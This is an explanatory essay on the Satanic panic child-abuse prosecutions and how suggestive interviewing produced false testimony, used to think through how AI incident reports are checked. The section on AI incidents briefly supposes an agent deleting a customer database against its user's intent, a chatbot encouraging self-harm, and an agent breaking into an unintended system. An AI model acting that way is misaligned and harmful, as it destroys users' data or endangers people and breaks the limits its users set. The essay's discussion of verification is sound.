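# The Satanic panic and the verification of AI incident reports

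## What was the Satanic panic, and why compare it with AI incident reports?

The Satanic panic was a wave of public alarm, strongest in the United States in the 1980s and early 1990s, about secret groups of devil-worshippers who supposedly abused, tortured and sacrificed children. Police, prosecutors and therapists pursued accusations against nursery-school staff, parents and neighbours, and courts sent dozens of people to prison. Some of the children in these cases had been sexually abused, but investigators never found an organised satanic conspiracy, and many of the convictions were later overturned.

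Sociologists call an episode like this a moral panic, meaning public alarm that is out of proportion to the evidence for a supposed threat. The idea goes back to the sociologist Stanley Cohen. Oake (2025), in *The Satanic Cult Conspiracy*, follows Cohen in adding that a moral panic needs "folk devils", people or groups who come to stand for the threat and take the blame for it. A moral panic can also form around a real danger if the alarm exceeds the evidence.

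Governments, courts and companies now regularly receive reports of artificial intelligence (AI) systems doing harmful things, and must decide which to act on. Companies have confirmed several serious incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The comparison with the Satanic panic is therefore about how people check claims, and does not presume that the claims are false.

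### The main cases

In 1980 the Canadian psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and a patient, Michelle Smith, published *Michelle Remembers*. The book described horrific abuse by a satanic cult in Smith's childhood, based on memories she had "recovered" in therapy. It sold very well, but nobody who investigated its story found evidence for it that did not depend on Smith and Pazder. According to Oake, people soon treated survivor stories of this kind as conclusive proof that the cults existed. The book also spread a detailed allegation of ritual abuse (the abuse of children in ceremonies by a group, usually an organised satanic one) widely before most of the criminal cases began.

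The earliest large group of prosecutions came in Kern County, California, where the first accusations date from 1982. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of overturned convictions, courts there convicted at least 30 people of child sexual abuse and related charges between 1984 and 1986. Eight more defendants accepted plea bargains that kept them out of prison. Only some of the accusations in this wave, in Kern County and elsewhere, involved satanic ritual. The more common accusation in Kern County was that adults had formed a "ring" to molest children together. The Los Angeles Times' *7 Who Were Sentenced to Record Molestation Terms Are Freed* reports that the seven defendants in one case, named after the Pitts family, were serving terms of 285 to 405 years when appeal courts ruled their convictions improper.

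John Stoll's case shows how little evidence a Kern County conviction could rest on. In June 1984, after a bitter divorce, Stoll's former wife told the sheriff's department that she suspected his lodger of molesting the couple's six-year-old son. Investigators questioned the boy and five of his friends. Several of the friends at first denied that anyone had touched them, but changed their answers after long and repeated questioning. The judge refused a defence request for medical examinations. Six boys testified, often contradicting one another, and the prosecution had no evidence to corroborate their testimony. In 1985 the jury convicted Stoll on 17 counts, and he received a 40-year sentence.

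The most famous case began in August 1983 in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. A mother told police that Ray Buckey, a teacher at the McMartin preschool, had sodomised her two-year-old son. Police arrested Buckey in September, released him, and sent a form letter to the parents of other pupils. The letter named Buckey, listed sexual acts that might have taken place, and asked parents to question their children. Many parents took their children to Children's Institute International, a Los Angeles centre for diagnosing child abuse, where staff told most of them that their children were victims.

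The accusations then spread to other teachers and to eight other nursery schools. They came to include animal mutilation and satanic-style sacrifice, and one ten-year-old described marching with classmates to a cemetery to dig up corpses. In March 1984 a grand jury indicted Buckey and six women, including his mother, sister and grandmother, on 115 counts. By May prosecutors had raised the total to 208, involving 41 children. Pazder and Smith met some of the McMartin parents and children, and one of the original prosecutors came to believe that the pair had influenced the children's testimony.

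A new district attorney, Ira Reiner, dropped the charges against five of the seven defendants in January 1986, citing "incredibly weak evidence". Ray Buckey and his mother, Peggy McMartin Buckey, went on trial in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *McMartin Verdict* (1990) reported that the jury acquitted them on 52 counts in January 1990 and deadlocked on 13 more. Prosecutors tried Ray Buckey again that summer on eight counts. The Los Angeles Times' *A Mistrial for Buckey* reported that the second jury also deadlocked, with a majority favouring acquittal on all but one count. The state then dropped the case, which had lasted seven years, cost more than $15 million and produced no convictions.

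Retellings often simplify this ending. Oake writes that Buckey won a full acquittal in 1990, but the last charges lapsed because two juries could not agree. Most of the jurors in the first trial said they believed someone had molested the children who testified, but they did not think the prosecution had proved who. Several blamed the videotapes of the interviews at Children's Institute International, which the jury foreman called "too biased, too leading". Another juror said, "We just didn't really know what happened." Time's *The Longest Mistrial* likewise concluded that nobody might ever learn whether the stories were true. Opinion has since shifted considerably in Buckey's favour, and Linder writes in *The McMartin Preschool Abuse Trial* that most people now recognise that he never committed the crime.

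Jordan, Minnesota, a town of fewer than 3,000 people, had its own case over the same period. In 1983 a mother told police that a neighbour had abused her daughter. Prosecutors later charged 24 adults with molesting 37 children, in some cases their own, according to Time's *Minnesota*. A jury acquitted the first defendants to stand trial, a married couple, in September 1984. In mid-October the county attorney, Kathleen Morris, dismissed the charges against the remaining 21, citing the strain on the children and a secret investigation "of great magnitude". That investigation concerned murder, because several of the children had begun to describe killings over the summer.

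Morris handed the matter to the state, and more than a dozen state and federal agents took over. In *Report on Scott County Investigations*, the state's attorney general wrote that they had found no credible evidence of any murder and too little evidence to file new abuse charges (Humphrey, 1985). One account was especially easy to check against a park ranger's diary. A twelve-year-old boy had described a group of adults and children carrying a body across a footbridge in the spring or summer of 1983 and dumping it in the river. The diary showed that a flood had swept the footbridge away that March and that nobody had replaced it until late summer. When agents told the boy this, he cried and said that he had invented the murders, but that he was still telling the truth about the sexual abuse.

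The agents could get no further on that second claim. James Rud, the neighbour at the centre of the Jordan case, pleaded guilty and gave agents the names of sixteen children he had abused. He had also accused eighteen other adults, but later took it back, saying he had wanted to please the prosecutor and earn a lighter sentence. For almost everyone else, Humphrey concluded that it was impossible to determine whether abuse had occurred or who had committed it. Officers had questioned the children too often and kept too few records. One nine-year-old was interviewed about twenty times, but the files held only four reports of those interviews. Officers had also made arrests before looking for physical evidence. Nine days after Rud's arrest, a police investigator saw a stack of video cassettes and what looked like pornography in Rud's trailer. He left when Rud's parents told him to, and when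 he came back the next morning, everything was gone. The careless investigation had put innocent people at risk and had probably also helped some abusers escape prosecution.

A commission appointed by Minnesota's governor separately examined the prosecutor's conduct. In *Report to Governor Rudy Perpich*, Olson, Scott and Gernes found that Morris had kept the officers' notes of the murder stories from the defence in the one case that went to trial, although the defence lawyers had asked for anything that might help their clients. The commission called this malfeasance. It also rejected, or heard no evidence for, most of the 36 allegations against Morris, including that she had caused the children to make false accusations.

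Rumours of satanic abuse reached Britain from about 1987, as the American panic was starting to fade. Oake describes the British panic as much smaller, with police who were more sceptical than their American counterparts, though the newspapers were no more sceptical. When the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, a large charity, held a press conference on the subject in 1990, most of the national media reported its claims as fact. Widespread doubt did not set in until the late 1990s.

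### Reversals and costs

Official opinion in the United States had begun to turn some years earlier. In 1992 Kenneth Lanning of the FBI warned in an *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* that nobody had been able to document widespread satanic abuse. Convictions took longer to undo. Twenty of the people Kern County sent to prison have since been exonerated, the last in 2008, and in most of these cases the children who had testified withdrew their accusations. In New Jersey an appeals court reversed the conviction of Kelly Michaels, a nursery-school teacher, after she had spent five years in prison, and her case prompted psychologists to run experiments on how questioning shapes what children say. Dan and Fran Keller, who ran a preschool in Texas, served 21 years. Oake, citing the registry, counts 60 exonerations connected with the panic, the most recent in 2023.

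Stoll served 20 years. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that at a hearing in January 2004, four of the men who had testified as boys said Stoll had never touched them, and several wept. A fifth had no memory of any abuse. Stoll's son held to the original accusation, and the court record contains no later retraction. The judge threw out the conviction that April because the questioning had made the children's testimony unreliable. California later declared that Stoll had committed none of the crimes and paid $704,700 in compensation, and Kern County settled for $5 million.

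Ray Buckey spent five years in jail and Peggy McMartin Buckey nearly two, though neither was convicted. The school closed, and its teachers lost their careers. The cases also harmed the children, whether or not anyone had abused them. In Jordan the authorities took children from their families for months at a time, and told some of them that admitting to abuse would help them go home. One therapist there believed that repeated interrogation had left a child unable to separate what had happened from what other people had told him. Linder writes that the McMartin case left hundreds of children emotionally damaged. Some of them still insisted after the verdict that they had told the truth. Another former pupil apologised publicly in 2005, in an article that the History News Network's *McMartin Pre-Schooler* reposted, and remembered only being happy at the school.

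### What an AI incident report describes

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to text with more text. A chatbot is a language model that people talk to through a message window. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. A chatbot can do damage mainly when a person acts on what it writes, while an agent can change files, spend money or enter other computers directly.

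An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, or could have. The term covers both a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm and an agent that breaks into a computer system nobody meant it to access. An incident report is anyone's account of such an event, checked or not, so a user's screenshot, a lawsuit and a company's own technical write-up all count.

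Three kinds of record appear often in these reports. A transcript is the record of one AI session, including the instructions, the model's outputs, its use of tools, and sometimes its reasoning text. A log is a computer system's automatic record of what happened on it. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, and it may not reflect what caused the model's behaviour.

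Suppose an AI agent told to tidy up a company's files deletes its customer database. The database server's log records when the deletion happened and which account ordered it. The transcript contains the user's instruction and the agent's command, so a reader can see whether anyone asked for the deletion. In its chain of thought, the agent wrote that the database looked like an old test copy. If that is why it deleted the database, the agent made a mistake. If it had good evidence that the data were live and that the user wanted them kept, the case starts to look like misalignment, which means a model knowingly acting against what its developer or user intended. The log is little help in telling which it was, so a newspaper headline could report the deletion accurately and still get the cause wrong.

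Very little of this kind of material existed in Kern County, where prosecutors had not much more than the children's words. Having it helps anyone checking an AI incident, though how much depends on whether the records are complete and who controls them. The McMartin and Jordan cases suggest why such records matter. Interviewers in the McMartin case videotaped their sessions, and jurors who watched the tapes could judge for themselves how the accusations had come about. In Jordan, so few of the interviews were documented in writing that a large team of experienced agents could not reconstruct where the children's statements came from. Someone who reads one alarming chatbot reply without the messages that led up to it is closer to the position of the Jordan agents than to that of the McMartin jurors.

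Both subjects raise the practical question of what a government, court or company must know about a report before acting on it. The answer probably differs among the three. A company can suspend an agent for a day on weak evidence and lose little if the report proves wrong. A court must decide whether the system caused the harm before awarding damages, and a legislature writes rules that will outlast the incident that prompted them. Delay can also do harm, as the cassettes in Rud's trailer show, so sometimes the right first response to an unverified report is to secure the evidence that same day.

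## How did interviews produce false allegations?

The Kelly Michaels case shows most clearly how questioning went wrong, because appeal judges reviewed the interviews and published long extracts. Michaels joined the Wee Care nursery in Maplewood, New Jersey, in September 1984 and worked there for seven months without a complaint. In April 1985 a nurse was taking a four-year-old pupil's temperature rectally when the boy said that his teacher did the same to him at nap time. His mother told the authorities. Investigators questioned dozens of children, and in 1988 a jury convicted Michaels on 115 counts. She was sentenced to 47 years in prison.

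The boy had volunteered his remark, but children volunteered very little of what followed. In *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994), the Supreme Court of New Jersey noted that none of the children described sexual abuse when interviewers simply let them say what they remembered. The judges thought it substantially likely that the questioning had influenced the children's memories. This problem is called contamination. When questions, other witnesses or publicity shape several statements, agreement between those statements proves less than it seems to.

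### Suggestive questions

A suggestive question conveys the answer the questioner expects or wants, and a user's prompt to a chatbot can do the same. Transcripts survive for 34 of the Wee Care children, and investigators asked 29 of them questions that stated or strongly implied that sexual acts had taken place. In the McMartin case, suggestion began before any specialist had met a child, when a police letter gave parents particular acts to ask about. The letter, which the website Famous Trials reproduces, mentioned "taking the child's temperature" as a possible pretext for abuse and asked whether their child had ever seen Ray Buckey tie up another child.

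*The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (Leichtman and Ceci, 1995) measured how far such questions can change an account. A man called Sam Stone visited eight nursery classrooms with a total of 176 children aged three to six. He said hello, commented on the story the teacher was reading, walked round the room and left after about two minutes.

Over the next four weeks an interviewer questioned each child four times. Some children heard only neutral questions. Others heard questions that assumed two invented misdeeds, such as whether Sam Stone had ripped a book with his hands or with scissors, and whether he had dirtied a teddy bear on purpose. The researchers also gave some of the children a stereotype of Sam Stone in advance by telling them twelve stories in which he was kind but clumsy and broke, spilled or lost things. Ten weeks after the visit a new interviewer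 asked every child the same questions, beginning with an open request to tell everything that had happened. The results for the three- and four-year-olds were as follows.

| What the children had heard | Described a misdeed in their open account (% of children) | Said it happened when asked about the book or bear (% of answers) | Said they saw it themselves (% of answers) | Kept to this when gently challenged (% of answers) |
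|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions only | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stories about a clumsy man | 0 | 37 | 18 | 10 |
| Suggestive questions | 21 | 53 | 35 | 12 |
| Both | 46 | 72 | 44 | 21 |

Five- and six-year-olds did better, but 30% of those who had heard both the stories and the suggestive questions still described a misdeed in their open accounts. Even the youngest children were very accurate when nobody had misled them, so small children can be reliable witnesses. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to each treatment to stop classmates from swapping details. Because there were only eight classrooms, some of the smaller gaps could reflect differences between classes, though the gap between the first and last rows seems too large for that.

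The Wee Care investigators described Kelly more harshly than the stories had described the clumsy man, telling 15 of the 34 children that she was in jail because she had done bad things. One three-year-old, whom the judges call R.F., repeated this in June 1985 but was certain that Kelly had never hurt her. In July she told a detective that Kelly was "a bad girl", though she knew of nothing bad that Kelly had done. When the detective asked what Kelly had done to make her bad, R.F. answered, "She readed."

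### Asking again after a denial

Small children often take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong or unwelcome. In one Wee Care interview, an investigator asked P.I., a boy of four and a half, whether Kelly had assaulted him with a fork. He said he had forgotten. The investigators asked again what she had done, the boy told them several times that he hated them, and they promised that he could go once he answered. Eventually he said he would try to remember, and when they asked what she had used, he said, "The fork." Someone who read only that answer would not know that, in the judges' extract, the investigator had mentioned the fork first.

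Repeated questioning can produce false accounts even without this kind of pressure. In an experiment published in 1994, Stephen Ceci and colleagues had an interviewer ask preschool children about real and invented events once a week for ten weeks. Each time, the interviewer told the child to think hard and say whether the event had ever happened. One invented event was catching a finger in a mousetrap and going to hospital to have the trap removed. A different interviewer then asked about the events again. The Committee of Concerned Social Scientists' *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* (1994), a submission to the court by outside researchers, reports that 58% of the children told a false story about at least one invented event, and 25% did so about most of them. The brief is an informed source but not a neutral one, because it was written partly by researchers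 who had run experiments of this kind and thought the Wee Care interviews very poor.

### Rewards, pressure and guessing

The Wee Care interviewers rewarded accusations and showed displeasure at denials. They gave mock police badges to children who cooperated and showed children the handcuffs from Michaels's arrest. A six-year-old boy, B.M., kept asking to leave. The investigator told him, "Don't be a baby," and offered him a tour of the jail if he helped.

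This sort of treatment appears to matter more than the wording of the questions. In *More than suggestion* (1998), Garven, Wood and colleagues tried interviewing techniques from the McMartin transcripts on preschool children who had met a visitor in their classroom. The 36 children interviewed this way made false accusations 58% of the time, compared with 17% for 30 children who were asked only suggestive questions. In *Allegations of wrongdoing* (2000), Garven and colleagues separately tested reinforcement, meaning rewards or disapproval that depend on the answer. They studied 120 children aged five to seven, who were older than most Wee Care pupils. The rate of false allegations was 35% among children who received reinforcement and 12% in the comparison group. An interviewer could therefore ask no leading questions and still produce false allegations by praising accusations.

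In interviews with 17 of the 34 Wee Care children, investigators also claimed that other children had already reported Kelly's bad behaviour. Near the end of B.M.'s interview, the investigator said he would hate to tell the boy's friends that B.M. did not want to help them. The judges write that B.M. still refused to implicate Kelly at all.

Researchers had studied this pressure less than the others, but the Committee of Concerned Social Scientists describes two suggestive findings. In an experiment by Pettit and colleagues, an actor knocked a cake to the floor in front of a preschool class. Seven children were elsewhere, but two weeks later six of them said they had been there. After a sniper fired on a school playground in 1984, some pupils who had not been there told researchers they remembered the attack. One boy, who had been away on holiday, described hearing the shots and seeing someone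 lying on the ground.

Matching stories from several children may add almost nothing to the first child's statement if the children have talked to one another or an interviewer has repeated one child's story to the next. The match can still look like corroboration, which is evidence for a claim that does not depend on the person who made it.

Interviewers also invited guesses. In 17 of the 39 recorded Wee Care sessions, they gave children cutlery along with dolls that had genitals, and they asked some children to imagine how Kelly might have hurt somebody. One boy, B.M., responded by using a doll to act out a smack with a wooden spoon. When he later said that he had never seen anyone get hurt, the investigator treated his guess as proof that he had, replying that he had already shown on the dolls what happened and adding, "unless you saw it happen you wouldn't really know, would you?"

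### An interviewer with one hypothesis

These techniques come easily to someone who is already certain that abuse took place. The investigator who carried out most of the Wee Care interviews testified that an interview was "in essence the beginning of the healing process", though nobody had yet established that the children had been abused.

Some interviewers defended persistent questioning by arguing that abused children are too frightened or ashamed to speak unless pressed. They were partly right, because an interviewer who asks only open questions will miss some real events. In a study that the Committee describe, researchers asked girls of five and seven about a medical check-up. Of the girls whose check-up had included a genital examination, 78% left it out when they described the visit in their own words, but most confirmed it when the researcher pointed to a doll and asked directly.

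If interviewers take an accusation as confirmation of abuse and a denial as a sign that the child fears the abuser, they cannot use the interview to tell an abused child from one who was not abused. The Wee Care investigators also did not probe answers that should have worried them. One boy, P.I., described an injury to himself and another boy that plainly had not happened, and the investigator went on to the next question without asking whether he was pretending.

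Even an interviewer who is trying to get an accurate report can pass a mistaken belief on to a child. In another experiment in the brief, preschool children played a touching game, and a month later an interviewer received a one-page sheet about what might have happened. She was told to begin with an open question, without leading the child, and then use whatever methods she thought would produce the most accurate report. When her sheet was accurate, the children made no false reports. When it contained errors, 34% of the three- and four-year-olds and 18% of the five- and six-year-olds confirmed at least one event that had never happened. Some of the children at first denied the event or hesitated, but sounded more convincing as the interview went on.

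Were the McMartin and Wee Care interviews unusual, or did most investigators question children in this way? Schreiber, Bellah and colleagues (2006), in *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases*, compared transcripts from the two cases with ordinary interviews by a child-protection service, 54 in all. Interviewers in one or both of the famous cases were significantly more likely to:

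- introduce new suggestive information
- offer praise, promises or rewards
- express disapproval or disbelief
- press the child to conform
- invite the child to pretend or speculate.

The comparison supports critics who complained that the experimenters had treated extreme questioning as normal, though its child-protection interviews came from only one service. Results from McMartin-style interviews are good evidence about McMartin and similar cases, but much weaker evidence about a child who has had one calm interview with a child-protection worker.

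### Why sincerity, confidence and detail did not settle the matter

In most of these cases, nobody seems to have been lying. The New Jersey judges called the investigation inept, but they blamed poor training and over-zealousness and did not find conscious bad faith. In the Los Angeles Times' *Jurors Say Prosecution Never Demonstrated Buckey Responsibility*, one McMartin juror, Julie Peters, said she thought the children believed what they were saying in court.

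Leichtman and Ceci suggest that a child may at first go along with an adult to be agreeable, or because adults usually know best. Each further conversation gives the child another chance to picture the event. After some weeks, the picture may be so vivid that a small child finds it hard to tell whether they saw the event or imagined it. The researchers could not tell from their data whether the children's memories had changed or the children were still going along with the adults.

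Other evidence indicates that some children believed what they said and others did not. In the mousetrap experiment, one boy's parents told him that the accident was imaginary, but two days later he protested to the interviewer, "But it really did happen. I remember it!" A girl whose testimony had helped to put a man on death row in Texas later withdrew it. She said that she had not been sure what she saw, but people had asked so many questions that she became confused, and she had claimed to be certain because she wanted to help. The man was twelve days from execution when she signed her retraction, and he later went free. Kyle Zirpolo, the former McMartin pupil who apologised in 2005, had testified to the grand jury as a child. He admitted in Zirpolo and Nathan's *McMartin Preschooler* (2005) that he had lied. Some children probably moved between belief and disbelief without anyone noticing.

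Adults judging a story usually look for detail, and suggestive questioning produces a lot of it. One child in the Sam Stone experiment said that Stone had taken the teddy bear into a bathroom, soaked it in hot water and smeared it with a crayon. In the second interview, the interviewer had offered the children a choice of places, including the bathroom, and a choice of substances, including crayons. The child seems to have added the hot water unprompted.

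Leichtman and Ceci showed videotapes of three children from the experiment to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony, and asked them to judge what Sam Stone had done. Overall, the professionals did no better than chance. They gave the lowest credibility rating to a quiet four-year-old who had said, correctly, that Sam Stone came in, said hello, walked around and left. They gave the highest to a three-year-old who had made every false claim on the list, including that there was a second Sam Stone. Her account was the longest and most detailed.

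The researchers acknowledged that their three hand-picked videotapes were a small sample. But they got the same result from more than 1,500 psychiatrists, social workers and psychologists who watched the same tapes, and professionals also performed at chance in a separate test with ten children from another study. After a child has been through weeks of suggestive interviews, how truthful the child seems is therefore weak evidence of whether the account is true.

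Consistency is not a much better test of whether an account is true. Nine children testified at the first McMartin trial, and the Los Angeles Times reported that they kept to their earlier accounts apart from minor inconsistencies. True memories would produce that pattern, but so would false ones that the children had rehearsed for several years.

### Are laboratory events too mild?

No researcher can ethically try to persuade a child that a teacher has raped her. A child might agree to a trivial false claim, such as that Sam Stone tore a book, and still reject one about her own body. Leichtman and Ceci thought that children might be harder to mislead about important real events, but that the number of interviews in real cases might make them easier to mislead. They cite estimates that children who testified in court had gone through an average of 4 to 11 official interviews, besides any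 questioning by parents and therapists.

Researchers responded by asking children about events that involved their bodies. In *I hardly cried when I got my shot*, Bruck, Ceci and colleagues studied children who had seen a paediatrician at age five. The male paediatrician had given each child an injection, and a female research assistant had read a story and handed out treats. About a year later, interviewers told some of the children in three separate sessions that the assistant had given the injection. The Committee reports that more than half of these children accepted false suggestions of this kind, and that 45% said the assistant had checked their ears and nose, which nobody had suggested.

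This answers only part of the objection, because the injection was real and the children were wrong about who gave it. But the abuser's identity was what the McMartin jurors felt unable to decide.

Ceci and Bruck came closer in a study of three-year-olds, whom they questioned straight after a medical check-up. They pointed to the genitals or buttocks of a doll and asked whether the doctor had touched the child there. Half of the children whom the doctor had not touched there said yes. In the study of girls aged five and seven, the corresponding figure was 9%. The reply to the objection is therefore strong for three-year-olds but much weaker for school-age children, at least after a single direct question. Experimenters also could not ethically use the threats and bribes that appear in the Wee Care transcripts, so their figures may understate the effect of the real interviews. No experiment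 can show whether a particular child in one of these cases was abused.

### What the recordings did

The McMartin prosecutors relied on the videotaped interviews in court, but the tapes helped the defence. The foreman of the first jury called them the key evidence that swayed him, and another juror complained that the children never got to say in their own words what had happened. The second jury had the same reaction. One member, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In the End, Jury Gave In to Confusion*, said the interviewers kept "leading them until they got what they wanted to hear". Other jurors worried that therapists had cut children off just as they began to say something spontaneous.

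Suggestive interviews can also discredit a child who is telling the truth. In the Los Angeles Times' *Experts Fault McMartin Child Interview Methods* (1990), child-development specialists said the questioning had made the children seem coerced, rehearsed and finally unbelievable. If any of the McMartin children had been abused, the interview tapes weakened their case too. Still, the tapes were useful to researchers as well as jurors. Garven and colleagues could draw the techniques they studied from the McMartin interviews, and Schreiber and colleagues could compare those interviews with ordinary ones, only because a record survived.

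The tapes recorded what the therapists asked, but many parents had already questioned their children at home after the police letter arrived, and nobody recorded those conversations. Peters said she could not tell from the tapes whether the children were describing real events or repeating what their parents had told them.

In the Michaels case the gap was much wider. The state's child-protection investigator began interviewing on 22 May 1985 but did not start taping until 19 June. No transcript exists for about half of the children he and his colleagues interviewed, and investigators destroyed some of the original notes. The jury convicted Michaels despite the recordings that did exist. It was appeal judges who later recognised how bad the questioning had been, after working through the interviews and asking how each answer had come about.

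The Committee argued that, with the first interviews missing, nobody could ever firmly conclude whether any abuse had happened at Wee Care. That may be slightly too strong, since physical evidence or an independent witness could in principle have settled the question, but it seems right about the children's own statements. Remarks in the later transcripts show that some children had handled the dolls in earlier sessions, and nobody can now find out what the adults had asked them to do with the dolls the first time.

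## How did unverified claims reach police training, courts and legislation?

Few people who came to believe in satanic abuse had watched an interview with a child. Most heard about the children's statements from magazines, television, lectures and colleagues, usually without the questions that had produced them. In 1986, Norris and Potter wrote in *Penthouse* that the Children's Institute had interviewed 389 former McMartin pupils, that all of them had described sexual abuse, and that 80% had physical evidence of it. Hodges and Ulsperger, who quote the passage in *A Historical and Theoretical Look at Ritual Abuse Laws Part II*, think it had an enormous effect on readers across the country. The passage does not mention how the interviewers had questioned the children.

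### The seminar circuit

Police officers heard the same claims in training. The seminars, which Kenneth Lanning of the FBI described in his *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse*, lasted one to three days, and many had the same speakers. A typical programme covered the history of witchcraft, heavy metal lyrics, Dungeons & Dragons, grave robbery, teenage suicide, child abuse and human sacrifice. Some speakers added a "Big Conspiracy" theory, in which satanists were responsible for the Second World War and Watergate and had infiltrated the Pentagon.

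Speakers tied these subjects together by calling all of them "satanism" and pointing to common symbols such as pentagrams. An officer could go home and find a pentagram on a wall or a damaged grave, just as the speaker had said. A pentagram shows only that somebody painted it, but Lanning thought that such provable facts made everything else seem proven too, including the murders.

The handouts often had no author or source, and officers photocopied them for colleagues until nobody knew where the information came from. In the material Lanning collected, the number of dates with satanic significance ranged from 8 to 110, and some speakers said that satanists might celebrate several days early or late. With the longer lists and that leeway, almost any crime would fall near a satanic holiday. At a national conference on child sexual abuse, Lanning watched more than 100 people copy down a list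 of 29 symptoms of satanic abuse in preschool children. One was a preoccupation with urine and faeces, which he suspected might be normal in a four-year-old.

Speakers also showed newspaper cuttings and recordings of tabloid television programmes as evidence. Officers accepted this material at these talks, even though they knew how badly reporters had covered their own cases and normally joked about such programmes. Lanning attributed this partly to religious faith. He also noticed that officers who found no serious satanic crime in their own area assumed they had been lucky and that it was happening elsewhere. Because officers in other areas assumed the same, nobody counted the places where police had looked and found nothing.

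This is Lanning's account alone, not a survey of the seminars, but few people were better placed to give it. He had advised on several hundred of these cases. He had believed the early allegations himself, and he organised the first national seminar on them at the FBI Academy in February 1985.

The claims also changed what investigators looked for. In one case, officers with a search warrant seized satanic paraphernalia and left behind the evidence that would have supported the victims' statements. In Utah, investigator Mike King walked through fields looking for bone fragments that might support a witness's story of a human sacrifice. He recalled investigators "getting spun up, much like the public was" in an interview for *Satanic Panic*, an episode of the podcast Cold.

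Sometimes even a lack of evidence counted in favour of the theory, so no search could count against it. A police "expert" on satanic crime told a therapist that a patient's stories of satanic murders in a small town in the Pacific Northwest were probably true, because the town was a hotbed of satanic activity. When the therapist pointed out that the town had almost no reported violent crime, the officer replied that this showed satanists were responsible, because if anyone had found bodies, the killers would have been somebody else.

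### Why strangers told the same story

Believers relied most on the fact that people who had never met described the same ceremonies. Lanning agreed that matching statements are powerful evidence if nobody has contaminated them. By the late 1980s, contamination was hard to rule out because survivors' memoirs, television programmes and support groups had spread the details across the country.

In one of his cases, experts on satanism vouched for a woman who said she was 15, deaf and mute, and had escaped after three years as a cult's prisoner. Investigators found that she was 27, could hear and speak, and had made at least three similar false reports. Her description of satanists matched the experts' because she had read the same books while she was a patient in mental hospitals.

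Therapists could pass the story on in a similar way. Prosecutors often told Lanning that an expert had examined the children and would stake his or her reputation on their truthfulness. When he asked how many such cases the expert had seen before, the answer was always none. Later, more of the experts had experience, but it often included training in identifying satanic ritual abuse. A therapist who had learned the signs at a conference might well ask patients about them and then have a new case to describe at the next conference.

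In the early 1980s, campaigners warned that strangers were abducting 50,000 American children a year. According to Lanning, many of the same people later repeated the number but attributed the abductions to satanists. The best estimate when he was writing, from a 1990 national study, was 200 to 300 abductions by strangers a year.

### Who gained from the claims

Lanning wrote that satanic crime had become "a growth industry" in which people earned money from lectures, books, tapes and television appearances. At one child-abuse conference, an exhibitor brought more than 50 different books on satanism and the occult and sold nearly all of them. Larry Jones, a police lieutenant in Boise, Idaho, founded the Cult Crime Impact Network, which charged fees to train police departments and communities. His newsletter had more than 2,000 subscribers. Hodges and Ulsperger think Jones was partly building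 his own reputation, but he may also have believed everything he taught.

Money explains only some of this. A number of officers resigned when their departments told them to cut back their work on satanism, which suggests they weren't only after an easy income. Some parents gained relief from guilt. Lanning heard parents say that an unannounced visit to the nursery would have been useless because the cult had sensors in the road and lookouts in the air. Adults who described abuse by cults received attention and sympathy, and therapists and police trainers gained standing as specialists.

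### Ritual-crime laws

In November 1989 the burned and dismembered body of a baby was found at a landfill near Rupert, Idaho. One rumour was that the child had died of pneumonia, frightened parents had abandoned the body, and animals had damaged it. A more popular rumour was that a satanic cult was responsible. Both houses of the legislature unanimously passed a law against the ritual abuse of children, and Governor Cecil Andrus signed it on 3 April 1990. That month Jones's newsletter gave readers in other states step-by-step instructions for getting a law of their own. Illinois and California later passed laws with similar wording.

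Hodges and Ulsperger argue that the legislation had a second cause. In March 1990 interviewers in California questioned a nine-year-old boy, known as "Timothy", whose family came from Rupert and who said he had seen people mutilate and burn babies. It is doubtful that his account led to the law, because the interviews took place only weeks before Andrus signed it, and nineteen months later the Lewiston Tribune (1991) still described a local boy's drawings of possible rituals as a recent find. The same article covered a vigil in Rupert, whose organisers wanted Andrus to investigate the baby's death. The state had therefore legislated against ritual abuse before anyone had established how the baby died.

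The boy may have been abused even if he did not witness the killing. In a letter in the Los Angeles Times' *Rupert and Rituals*, someone who had spoken to the newspaper about the case complained that the argument over whether the boy had witnessed it was obscuring his needs as a victim of continuing abuse.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Ritualized abuse of a child*, which is still in force, makes seven kinds of act a special crime when someone commits them in front of a child "as part of a ceremony, rite or any similar observance". The list closely follows the allegations. It includes putting a living child into a coffin with human remains, and a mock marriage to a "representation of any force, or deity" in some versions of the law, followed by sexual contact. It also includes drugging a child to dull the memory of a crime, which believers gave as one reason victims remembered so little.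 Most of these acts must have been illegal already, though a simulated sacrifice may not have been. An adult convicted a second time can be sentenced to life in prison.

Hodges, in *A Historical and Theoretical Look at Ritual Abuse Laws*, counts five states that have or once had a ritual abuse law: California, Idaho, Illinois, Louisiana and Texas. The Texas law had a firmer basis than Idaho's. According to Kondos's student presentation, *"Satanic Panic" spurs anti-ritual legislation in Texas*, legislators were reacting to the ritual murder of a Texas student, Mark Kilroy. A drug-smuggling gang did kill Kilroy in Mexico, but his murder was not evidence of a network abusing children in nurseries. Texas removed the law from its penal code four years later.

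The evidence in Montana was much thinner. Minutes of the Montana House Judiciary Committee (1993) record that Representative Marjorie Fisher introduced a ritual-abuse bill at the request of a psychologist. Fisher said that several people involved in the rituals had contacted their county attorneys but wanted to stay anonymous because cult members had threatened their lives. If the threats were real, these people had good reason to hide, but their anonymity left the committee unable to question them.

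Lanning opposed these laws, although he wanted police to investigate every allegation thoroughly. He argued that proving that a defendant was a satanist served no purpose and could help the defence. Someone who claimed to have acted under the influence of spirits might plead insanity, and a religious motive could make it harder to prove a sexual one.

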